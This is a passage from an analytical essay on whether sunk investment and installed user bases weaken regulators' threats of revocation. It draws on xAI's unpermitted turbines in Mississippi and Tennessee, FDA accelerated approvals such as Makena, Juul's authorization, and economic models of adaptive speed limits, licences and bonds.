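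Building a data centre differs from launching a product because hardly any of its users live nearby. If a county closed one that runs Grok, users could switch to another chatbot, but the county would lose construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue, and the company's lenders and suppliers would lose money. A data centre is therefore a fairly good test of whether investment protects a company that few local people rely on, as the 1961 reactor case might have been. General Motors' losses on Cruise fell mostly on its own shareholders, whereas closing a data centre would also hurt the local government.

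### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024 and powered it with as many as 35 gas turbines. It first applied for air permits about six months later, according to E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. Until July 2025 the company ran all of them unpermitted and without equipment to cut the pollutants that form smog.

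Fortune (2025) reported that, according to local officials, an exemption let the company run the turbines for up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and more than 364 days had passed anyway. The county's view also conflicted with longstanding federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

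On 2 July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Opponents had wanted the department to shut xAI down and fine the company. According to the Tri-State Defender, the department said xAI met all applicable rules and the 15 turbines would have equipment to cut nitrogen oxides. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI was still using turbines the permit did not cover.

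### Sixty-nine turbines in Southaven

xAI's next data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis but draws power from Southaven, just across the state line. On 29 July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that it needed no air permit for turbines that stayed on trailers and left within 12 months. The department classed these as "mobile sources". The first turbines arrived three days later.

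The federal view was different. In January 2026 the EPA finished a rule on turbine emissions. According to EPA (2026), the rule exempts portable turbines only if the agency regulates them as nonroad engines, a category for movable machines such as generators. The law firm Clark Hill says the exemption will take effect only if the EPA first writes emission standards for such turbines. E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI* treats the rule as a rebuff to xAI, although the rule also loosened limits on nitrogen oxides.

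xAI kept adding turbines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, a settlement of 30 July 2026, includes an inventory with the date each one arrived.

| Date | Temporary turbines | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | 0 | State says no permit is needed |
| End of August 2025 | 18 | |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | EPA finishes its rule later that month |
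| 11 March 2026 | 27 | State issues a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| End of April 2026 | 43 | The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued |
| 10 June 2026 | 60 | Justice Department backs xAI six days later |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | Last day for adding turbines under the settlement |

xAI did not tell the state before adding more turbines, and the department said in May that it didn't have to. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether there was any limit, the department said it was "evaluating the situation". *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts a count that Reuters published in July with the 27 that xAI had acknowledged in January. The inventory suggests that 27 was correct in January but badly out of date by July.

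The settlement came two days before the first turbines reached their 12-month limit. xAI said supply problems had delayed its permanent turbines, and Mississippi let it run 13 of the temporary ones until the end of 2026, up to five months past the limit. The state also agreed that xAI had not broken its air-permit rules. In return, xAI accepted a retirement date for every turbine, emissions tests on the cleanest 14, and a ban on adding more. A turbine that breaches the conditions loses its exemption.

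The state extended the deadlines for 13 turbines, all with the better pollution controls, while 11 dirtier ones that arrived in August 2025 had to stop on time. But the schedule allowed 58 of the 69 turbines to run in early December 2026, and the last has until July 2027 to stop.

### The lawsuits, and where they stand

The NAACP sued in April 2026. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose fines, according to Earthjustice's case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice's lawyers estimate that the 27 turbines in the complaint, half a mile from the nearest homes, could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Residents filed a separate class action over the noise.

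In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. The department argued that the group was threatening to "shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations, the Mississippi Free Press reported. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, and the Pentagon's chief AI officer also wanted the case dismissed, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

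Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October and xAI's on 30 October. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's assurance to xAI does not bind a federal court. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, gives the maximum penalty as $124,426 a day for each violation. A year would cost xAI up to $45 million if the court counted the whole plant as one violation, or up to about $1.2 billion if it counted each of 27 turbines.

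The ruling let the case continue but did not order xAI to turn anything off. The state responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it, but promised to follow the law once the litigation ended. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reported that the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines on 10 November. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* said the regulator had ruled "in favor of itself".

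Mississippi has been stricter about water. In July 2026 its inspectors confirmed that xAI had started building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. The company told investors it might have to pay up to $6.1 million in fines, according to Alex Rozier's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). That is about 0.03% of the $20 billion cost of the data centre it plans there.

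### Did the investment cause the leniency?

xAI ran up to 35 turbines without permits in Memphis and later got a permit for 15. In Southaven it ran 69 and got a permit for 41. The temporary turbines in Southaven had a combined rated capacity of nearly 1.8 gigawatts, while the permanent plant will have 1.2, according to a company statement in the Memphis Flyer.

Regulators approved every turbine xAI asked for, 15 in Memphis and 41 in Southaven. The Southaven permit also covers new machines, and only 27 temporary turbines were on site when the state issued it. The gap between the number of turbines xAI had built and the number approved therefore mostly reflects the company's plans, and is weak evidence of how firm the regulators were.

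Mississippi granted its exemption before the first turbine arrived, so turbines already in place cannot explain it. The state may have wanted the investment, and in March the company was still promising "lasting economic growth, job creation" in return for the permanent permit. Although the effect on the neighbours' air is the same, a government that relaxes its rules to attract a business is different from one that later finds them too costly to enforce.

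A legal duty, rather than xAI's existing investment, may explain why the board voted unanimously for the permanent permit. Stribling reports in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven* that regulators must approve projects that meet pollution standards even if residents object. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) disputes that the permit was lawful. If the regulators were right about their duty, they would have had to approve the same plant even if xAI had not yet built anything.

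The 13 extensions are the best evidence that investment weakened enforcement. The state had set a 12-month condition, and changed it when xAI could not comply without losing power. But the state gave extra time only to the cleaner turbines. It could also have asked xAI to run fewer computers until the permanent turbines arrived, which would have cost the company money without closing the data centre.

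Judge Brown, who as a federal judge does not face voters, has been less accommodating. If xAI loses the case, she may face a harder decision between fining the company and turning off machines that its data centre needs. The amount xAI has built would count heavily in its favour only at that stage.

The EPA plans to revise what counts as beginning "actual construction" under its air-permit programme, according to its page for data-centre developers. That definition determines how much a company may build before a regulator makes a decision.

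### Commitments of $895 billion

The sums are far larger at national scale. Fortune reported that Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of 2 November 2026. Its revenue in the previous quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

Anthropic has not yet spent the money it has committed, so that money is not yet a sunk cost. But its suppliers may already be borrowing and building to fulfil these contracts. If a regulator stopped Anthropic's business, the suppliers and their lenders would bear some of the loss, depending on the contracts' cancellation terms.

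AI investment has also affected national growth figures. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. That category includes much spending unrelated to AI. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. The 92% figure therefore does not measure what the country would lose if AI investment stopped, though a president facing re-election might give that distinction little weight.

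Most regulatory decisions would put only a small part of this investment at risk, because a data centre that runs one AI model can run another, whereas a reactor can do little except produce power. When Anthropic shut off Fable, its customers moved to older Claude models or to competitors' models, which also needed computers. Withdrawing one model therefore destroys much less value than the buildings cost. An order to slow down the whole industry would put more of the investment at risk, since no other developer could take over the idle machines.

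### Would the government rescue an AI company?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI infrastructure. After an outcry, Friar said OpenAI was not seeking a government "backstop", and Sam Altman wrote that it neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and, he reasoned, others would take the place of one that failed.

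That argument is good for one company failing by itself, but weaker if several fail together, perhaps because they borrowed against the same forecast of demand. Farhi and Tirole expect a rescue in that situation. A promise not to rescue companies is also easy to break when conditions worsen. Lenders who doubt the promise will charge AI companies less interest than the risk warrants, so the companies will build more.

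A rescue would not necessarily protect a company from regulation, however. A government could pay a failed developer's suppliers, or keep its data centres open under a new owner, and still withdraw an unsafe model. It would even have more control over a company that needed its money. The main danger for a regulator is that officials who have just spent public funds saving a company will be reluctant to do anything that lowers its value.

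### What investors lost on 14 September

AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September 2026, after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The fall suggests that investors thought a slowdown was at least possible and would cost them money.

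The price change is weak evidence about how regulators would behave. The call came from company leaders, and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of a voluntary pause, or they may have decided that the technology was more dangerous than they had assumed. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned the week before with a public warning, and senators were discussing new powers over AI developers, so the change cannot be attributed to one cause. Shareholders' losses also differ from the public's, since part of a share price may reflect profits a company earns by imposing risks on other people.

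The market's fall did not end the Senate talks either. The Republican leader, John Thune, said that same Monday that Congress could set guardrails without hurting America's position in the AI race. President Trump said existing powers were enough, which made a new law unlikely, but he had opposed new AI rules well before that.

### Influence without building anything

Companies can also buy political influence directly, and the AI industry's money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

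The number of a group's candidates who win is not a very good measure of its influence. If a group supports ten safe incumbents, all ten will probably win, but the group won't have changed any of the results. It may still gain access to the winners, and a politician may avoid an issue just because a well-funded group might spend against them.

This kind of influence doesn't depend on a firm having already deployed anything, so it is a serious rival explanation for leniency towards xAI. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and the Trump administration's Justice Department later tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit. But five months before that, the same administration's EPA had declined to endorse the turbine exemption. The Justice Department also cited the military's need for AI, a reason unrelated to donations.

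Anthropic's experience weakens the case that investment alone can tie a regulator's hands. The Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw Fable in June 2026 despite its huge valuation and the Pentagon's reliance on its models. That same month, xAI had the administration's support in court. The two disputes involved different laws and harms, but a company's relations with the White House seem to explain the contrast better than the amount it had invested.

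## How often are conditional approvals enforced in medicine and tobacco?

Two AI companies and six self-driving cases are too few to rule out most explanations of a regulator's behaviour, but medicine offers hundreds of cases. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs on condition that they complete a further trial, usually by a stated date. Its public lists show which of these approvals were later withdrawn. The FDA also regulates tobacco, and it had to decide what to do about e-cigarettes that people were already buying.

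### Permission first, proof later

Drug companies normally have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better before they can sell it. For a disease that progresses slowly, that can take many years. During the AIDS crisis, patients were dying while the trials ran, so the FDA created a faster route called accelerated approval. It covers drugs for serious conditions that have few other treatments.

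The company measures something that changes early, such as whether a tumour shrinks. If the FDA thinks this result, called a surrogate endpoint, is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, it can approve the drug. The company can then sell it, but the label must mention the uncertainty, and the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients actually do better. If they do, the FDA grants full approval.

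The FDA can withdraw a drug's accelerated approval if the follow-up trial doesn't confirm its benefit. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for companies, lists three other grounds: failing to pursue the trial with due diligence, other evidence that the drug isn't safe or effective, and misleading promotion. The law allows the FDA to withdraw approval on any of these grounds but doesn't require it to. After a failed trial, the agency therefore faces a time inconsistency problem, because withdrawal is harder once patients rely on the drug.

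The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, so it can withdraw approval for one use and leave the others in place. According to the FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of former cancer approvals, the drugs Keytruda, Opdivo and Tecentriq have lost approval for seven uses between them. All three stayed on sale for other cancers.

Early permission has benefits. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022.

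### Confirmed, withdrawn or overdue

Three recent counts give similar results. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers every accelerated approval up to the end of 2024. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers one more year but leaves out vaccines and gene therapies. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers only cancer drugs.

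| Count | Approvals covered | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344, from 1992 to 2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Ronnebaum | 1992 to 2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| *Predictors of withdrawal* | 167 cancer uses, from 1992 to 2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |

In the cancer study, the median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal. Most of the unresolved approvals are recent; Friends of Cancer Research found that the FDA had granted 79% of them within the previous five years.

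Companies often miss their deadlines for confirmatory trials. One study followed 177 of these trials for drugs approved between 2012 and mid-2021, and 54% were late, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Of the late trials, 24 eventually finished, a median of 1.8 years after the due date. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Half were less than five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was almost five years late.

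The FDA rarely withdraws an approval because a company is late with its confirmatory trial. In Ronnebaum's count, the FDA withdrew only 3% of all accelerated approvals because nobody was running the trial, compared with 8% because the drug showed no clinical benefit. The FDA therefore seems much more willing to act on a bad result than on a missing one, which gives a company that expects a bad result a reason to delay the trial.

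These percentages don't measure enforcement, because most of the drugs passed their trials and the FDA had no reason to withdraw them. An enforcement rate would be the share of failed drugs that the FDA removed. The "confirmed" column includes some drugs that failed but received full approval anyway, and others that passed an undemanding test. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report on cancer drugs that the FDA first approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. Of those that later received full approval, a third had not been shown to help patients live longer or better. Some of those drugs may still work, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides its effect on survival.

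### Why most companies give in

Manufacturers themselves asked the FDA to withdraw approval in 92% of the cases Ronnebaum counted. Fortune (2023) reported that they usually did so after the agency had made clear it would otherwise order removal. For example, Gilead gave up approval for one use of its cancer drug Trodelvy after discussions with the FDA, because a trial had found no improvement in survival.

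This suggests that companies believe the threat. But they may also have little to lose, since demand for a drug falls when it fails its trial. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a study of cancer drugs that lost approval for one use but stayed on the market for another. Doctors prescribed them less once the negative trial result came out. A drug company also needs the FDA's approval for every future product, so it has good reason not to fight over a failed one.

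Companies have formally contested a withdrawal only three times. Genentech fought for 11 months to keep Avastin approved for breast cancer after four further trials had failed to show a benefit. Oncopeptides contested the withdrawal of Pepaxto, a blood cancer treatment, for seven months. The dispute over Makena lasted 30 months.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one trial, in which women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, and it was not designed to measure that. The FDA thought that fewer early births would probably mean healthier babies, and told the company to run a second trial to check.

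The second trial, PROLONG, had 1,708 participants, almost four times as many as the first. In 2019, it failed to confirm the benefit. The women who took Makena were about as likely as the others to give birth before 35 weeks, and their babies were no healthier. These findings also cast doubt on the result that had justified approval.

In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the drug's approval, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, the FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it, partly because the two sides argued over documents and procedure. The manufacturer could sell the drug throughout.

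Covis Pharma, which had bought the manufacturer, argued that PROLONG had mostly enrolled lower-risk women outside the United States. It wanted to keep Makena on sale for a high-risk group while it ran another trial. Its evidence for that group came from 87 of the 1,708 participants. Covis also warned that withdrawal would leave Black women, who have preterm births more often, without a treatment.

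Several organizations supported the company. The National Consumers League testified on behalf of the Preterm Birth Prevention Alliance, a coalition of 15 advocacy groups partly funded by Covis, according to Associated Press' *FDA pushes to remove pregnancy drug, company pushes back* (2022). According to Citeline's *Makena*, two American societies of obstetricians had recommended the treatment for about two decades and changed their advice only after the FDA's final order. Some patients believed that Makena had helped them, and some doctors worried that women would turn to less regulated versions mixed by compounding pharmacies.

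The obstetricians had reasons apart from company money for wanting to offer patients a treatment, but the FDA's analysts found no sign in either trial that the drug worked better for Black women. The agency's outside advisers voted 15–0 that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit, and 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial.

In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for a 21-week wind-down, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused, and on 6 April it withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions with immediate effect (FDA, 2023). Doctors could still prescribe doses that had already shipped, according to Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023). The FDA had never before forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market entirely.

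The FDA did remove Makena, even though patients wanted it, specialists recommended it and it had no approved substitute. But removal took four years from the failed PROLONG trial, a third of the drug's time on the market. Covis told the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since the trial results, so many doctors had stopped prescribing Makena without waiting for the FDA. Others kept giving women a drug with known risks and no proven benefit.

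### Families who wanted an unproven drug

The FDA was less firm with Sarepta, which makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe muscle-wasting disease that begins in childhood. In 2016 it approved the company's Exondys 51, which raised levels of a missing muscle protein to less than 1% of normal. Key FDA staff had thought at least 10% was needed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that Sarepta has missed its deadline for confirming that the drug works but still sells it.

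The FDA granted accelerated approval to Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, in 2023. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and untreated children by 1.9, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA still granted full approval for patients who could walk, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency told Sarepta to stop shipping the drug, without following the usual withdrawal procedure. Families protested, and the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk.

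Sarepta had treated about 1,000 patients with Elevidys, far fewer than used Uber in any large city. In the earlier worked example, disruption depends on both scale, K, and how badly each person is affected, c. Parents of a child with a fatal disease and no good alternative will fight hard even if there are few of them. The FDA kept the restriction for patients who could not walk, so the families did not get everything they wanted.

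### What Congress changed in 2022

Congress acted after a dispute over another drug, the Alzheimer's treatment Aduhelm. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2021 although the agency's outside advisers had voted against it, and three of the advisers resigned. The following year an inspector general found that companies had not finished confirmatory trials for 104 drug applications. For 35 of them, at least one trial was past its completion date, and four were between five and 12 years late, RAPS reported.

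The law that Congress passed in December 2022 changed three things:

- The FDA can insist that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves the drug, and it must set the conditions for the trial by the day of approval.
- Companies must report on the trial every 180 days instead of once a year.
- A company that contests a withdrawal gets a written appeal and a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a deputy, in place of a hearing like Makena's. The public can still comment, and the company can ask for a panel of outside advisers if none has already considered the matter.

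Starting the trial early matters because approval makes it harder to recruit patients, and without enough patients the regulator may lose its best chance of learning whether the drug works. Few people will accept a 50% chance of a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the real drug. The patient representative on the Makena panel said that, if the drug stayed on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial.

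Companies seem to have responded. Of 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, only a vaccine for a tropical disease had no confirmatory trial underway or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?*. Cancer drugs took an average of 3 years to reach full approval when the confirmatory trial had started by the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years when it had not, according to FDA figures reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Part of that gap may exist because trials that are easier to run are also easier to start early.

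The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 Americans, and let the manufacturer wait until the following year to start enrolling patients in its trial.

It is harder to tell whether the law made withdrawals more common. The FDA lists 31 withdrawn cancer uses, none before 2011 and 23 since the start of 2021. But 14 of those 23 came before the law took effect, so the FDA had already begun to use its old powers more often. Pepaxto, the only contested case under the new procedure, took seven months, which is much faster than Makena but only four months faster than Avastin under the old rules. Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer centre, still called the process "arduous" and said that such fights take reviewers away from other drugs (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*).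 A company can therefore make revocation harder for the FDA by contesting it.

### Juul and the deadlines that moved

Under a 2009 law, a company needs the FDA's authorization to sell a new tobacco product. The FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes only after they were widely on sale, and it let existing products stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. It then postponed the application deadline by several years, but health groups won a court order that brought it forward.

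Juul sold its e-cigarettes from 2015 under the FDA's policy of deferring enforcement, according to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025), and became the dominant American seller. E-cigarette use among high school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019 (Prevent Cancer Foundation's *In a setback for youth prevention, FDA authorizes Juul*). Juul applied for authorization in 2020 and kept selling while the FDA worked through a huge backlog of applications.

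In 2022 the FDA rejected Juul's application and ordered its products off the market, citing gaps and contradictions in the company's safety data. A court quickly put the order on hold at Juul's request, and the FDA then suspended it to review the application again, so Juul's products stayed in the shops. In July 2025 the FDA authorized the Juul device and its tobacco and menthol refills, but sweet and fruity flavours remained off the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Juul Gets FDA Authorization to Sell E-Cigarettes, Cartridges* (2025).

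Juul's size didn't stop the FDA from trying to ban its products, but that size may have helped the company later meet the legal standard for selling them. The law requires the agency to weigh a product's benefits to adult smokers against its risks, including the risk to young people who would otherwise not use nicotine. Juul's new evidence included a two-year study in which many adult smokers switched completely to its products (FDA). Juul already had customers because it had started selling without waiting for permission, and a company that had waited would have found it much harder to collect evidence like that.

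The decision may still have been right if enough smokers switched. But teenagers bore much of the risk during the ten years that Juul sold its products without authorization. A group of senators objected to the decision, arguing that the law puts the burden of proof on manufacturers (Office of Senator Durbin, 2025).

By July 2025 the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, and it said that no others could lawfully be sold. Shops sold many others anyway, including disposable devices imported from China. The rule was clear, but there were too many sellers for the FDA to pursue. Regulators had a similar problem with commercial drones a decade earlier.

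### How far the comparison carries

Patients and doctors resemble a technology company's installed base in some ways. But the FDA sees trial results before anyone can buy a drug, and for decades it has had the legal power to refuse or withdraw drugs. The manufacturer also knows from the first day of sales which trial could end its approval. California let Cruise and Waymo expand without a comparable test, and Fable 5 launched without a licence. The FDA's record may therefore show what a regulator can do with well-written conditions, rather than how a typical regulator behaves.

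Withdrawing a failed drug is also unusually easy in one respect, because patients give up little benefit. If Makena did not work, its ordinary benefit (b in the worked example) had fallen to about zero, however strongly women felt about the drug. A robotaxi service or an AI model that proves dangerous will usually still be useful to most of its customers, who would lose that benefit if regulators stopped it.

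The totals also mix drugs that tens of thousands of people could take with drugs for a few hundred, so they cannot show whether having more users protects a product from revocation. E-cigarettes are probably closer to the technology cases than drugs are, because people who use e-cigarettes value them, some of the harm falls on others, and the companies built their market before the regulator made a decision.

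## What would make a threat of revocation believable?

A regulator can make a threat of revocation more believable by making revocation less damaging, or by giving the firm something else to lose. The earlier worked example shows how much each remedy can do. In that example, a firm at a scale of 10 did harm of 50 after bad news, but stopping it would have done harm of 60, so the regulator left it alone. The firm therefore had no reason to spend money on safety.

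### Letting a firm grow as evidence comes in

The most direct remedy is a cap on scale, K. In the example, the regulator revokes after bad news only if the firm is smaller than 8, so a cap of 6 keeps the threat credible and the firm pays for safety. The public then gains 3.6 on average, counting the product's ordinary benefits as well as harm and disruption, whereas it loses 15 if the firm grows to 10 and skips the safety spending.

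The cap makes the public worse off if the firm would have been careful anyway. A firm at a scale of 10 that spent on safety without any threat would bring the public an average benefit of 5, and capping it at 6 would reduce that benefit by 1.4. The regulator also has to choose the cap before it knows how severe the harm might be. If harm per unit turned out to be 3 instead of 5, the regulator would revoke only below a scale of 4. A cap meant to deter moderate harm therefore has to be lower than one meant to deter severe harm, which may be hard to explain to the public.

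A fixed cap also doesn't adjust to what the regulator learns as the firm grows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo work out how a cap should rise. In their model, nobody knows at the start whether a technology is good or bad for society. People can learn by scaling it up and watching what happens, or by holding its scale steady and waiting. Scaling up is risky because the technology cannot shrink again, while waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good. The two kinds of learning can interact. For example, some side effects might appear only after many people have used a product for several years, so neither a long small trial nor a short large one would reveal them.

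The firm gives more weight to good outcomes, relative to bad ones, than society does. Suppose society gains 1 per unit of scale if the technology is good and loses 1 if it is bad, while the firm gains 1 but loses only 0.5, because other people bear half the harm. Society would want to go ahead only if the probability that the technology is good was above one half, but the firm would go ahead at any probability above one third. The firm may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

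The regulator in the model sets the cap by asking what it would do if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. In each period it would scale up to some level, stop there, and decide again in the next period with whatever it had learned. That path becomes the legal limit, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit. Below the limit, the firm can do as it likes without paying tax.

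Their first theorem shows that the speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee to a regulator who doesn't know what the firm will learn or how far its interests differ from society's. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, since the firm might know nothing extra. The speed limit always does at least that well. If the firm goes right up to the limit, it follows the regulator's own plan. If it stops short, it has some reason for caution, and society would want to be at least as cautious. With the payoffs above, the firm holds back once it thinks the technology has less than a one-third chance of being good, and by then society wants it to hold back too.

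The second theorem is about time inconsistency. A policy passes the test if the regulator would never want to replace it partway through, even after events that the policy should have prevented, because no alternative would do at least as well in every case and better in some. The speed limit passes. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only policy that both passes and has the best worst-case guarantee. Other policies with the same guarantee have the same cap but pay or charge the firm differently on the way up to it. For example, a policy that rewards the firm for continuing encourages it to carry on after bad news, and the regulator would later want to take the reward away.

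These theorems support a narrower promise than revocation. Because the technology cannot shrink, the regulator in the model never withdraws anything. It only has to refuse further growth until it learns more, and it wants to refuse at the time, because growth would be a bad bet given what it knows. The model also leaves out the main difficulties in the earlier cases:

- The regulator cares only about society, so neither lobbying nor an election can influence it.
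- It can measure scale and enforce the cap perfectly.
- There is only one firm, so no rival at home or abroad can overtake it while it waits.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. They also think AI may still be some distance from warranting such a policy. Their results also hold when people can make the technology safer over time, through research or new institutions, even if making it safer becomes harder at larger scale.

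Threatening to refuse further growth still has some value, because regulators have limited the growth of large firms before. New York capped ride-hailing licences in 2018, though it probably would not have banned the services.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, explains why a limit should be hard. It studies a firm that learns only by developing a technology further, so there is nothing to gain from waiting. The best guarantee comes from a fixed fee to take part, no extra charge as development proceeds, and a quota that the firm may not exceed. Koh and Sanguanmoo liken this arrangement to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out new products without immediately facing all the usual rules. By 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member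 states to set them up for AI.

Because the firm pays nothing extra below the quota, it remains free to stop in response to bad news. The quota itself deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, when confidence in the technology is high enough for the firm to continue but too low for society to want it to. For example, a technology might have a 40% chance of being safe and, if it is unsafe, a 10% chance at each stage of development of causing a disaster that reveals the danger. The estimated chance that it is safe rises to 43% after one stage without a disaster, 45% after two and 48% after three. With the payoffs above, the firm wants to continue every time. Society, judging each stage on its own, would agree only after the fourth stage without a disaster, when the estimate passes 50%. The chance of a disaster during those four stages is about one in five. Under a simple tax on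 development, this kind of learning can make society's losses arbitrarily large.

If the regulator is also learning, it should change the quota, but only when its own view of the danger changes. The money a firm has spent on reaching the quota is no reason to raise it. California didn't meet this standard in August 2023, when it let Cruise and Waymo expand without evidence that would change its view of the danger.

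### Licences that run out

A regulator can also issue a short licence that expires unless it is renewed. If a timid or overworked regulator does nothing, a firm with a permanent licence keeps running, whereas a firm with a short one has to come back with evidence, as Uber did in London. The harm, hK, and the disruption, cK², stay the same, but in the worked example expiry raises p, the chance that the regulator acts after bad news. The firm starts paying for safety once p is above one third.

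Renewal can become a formality, though, because closing a large firm on the day its licence expires hurts its customers as much as closing it on any other day. A regulator can also extend an awkward deadline, as Mississippi did for 13 of xAI's turbines. Expiry probably helps most when the regulator's problem is delay or political pressure, and least when people depend on the service.

Short licences also deter investment. The firm in the example spends 1 per unit and earns 1.5. If that income arrives evenly over five years, the firm earns only 0.6 during a two-year licence, so it will build only if it expects a renewal. The regulator can promise to renew the licence of any firm that meets stated conditions, but the firm has to believe that promise as well as the threat of revocation. Such an arrangement is easier to make for an app than for a power station that takes decades to pay for itself.

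### Bonds

A bond can work even if the regulator would never shut the firm down. The firm deposits money before it expands and forfeits it if it breaks its conditions. Suppose the firm is at a scale of 10 and deposits B per unit. After bad news, it loses the deposit but the service continues. The firm earns 5 − 5B on average if it skips the safety spending and 3 − B if it pays for safety, so it earns more by paying for safety when B is above 0.5. A total deposit of a little over 5, about a third of the firm's revenue, is enough.

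A regulator can also keep money it already holds more easily than it can collect a fine from a company with good lawyers. The Federal Aviation Administration collected only a fraction of the fines it first sought from Pirker and SkyPan.

Fines can also be too small to matter. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI models, would have allowed civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one continuing violation would have been roughly half a percent of its revenue.

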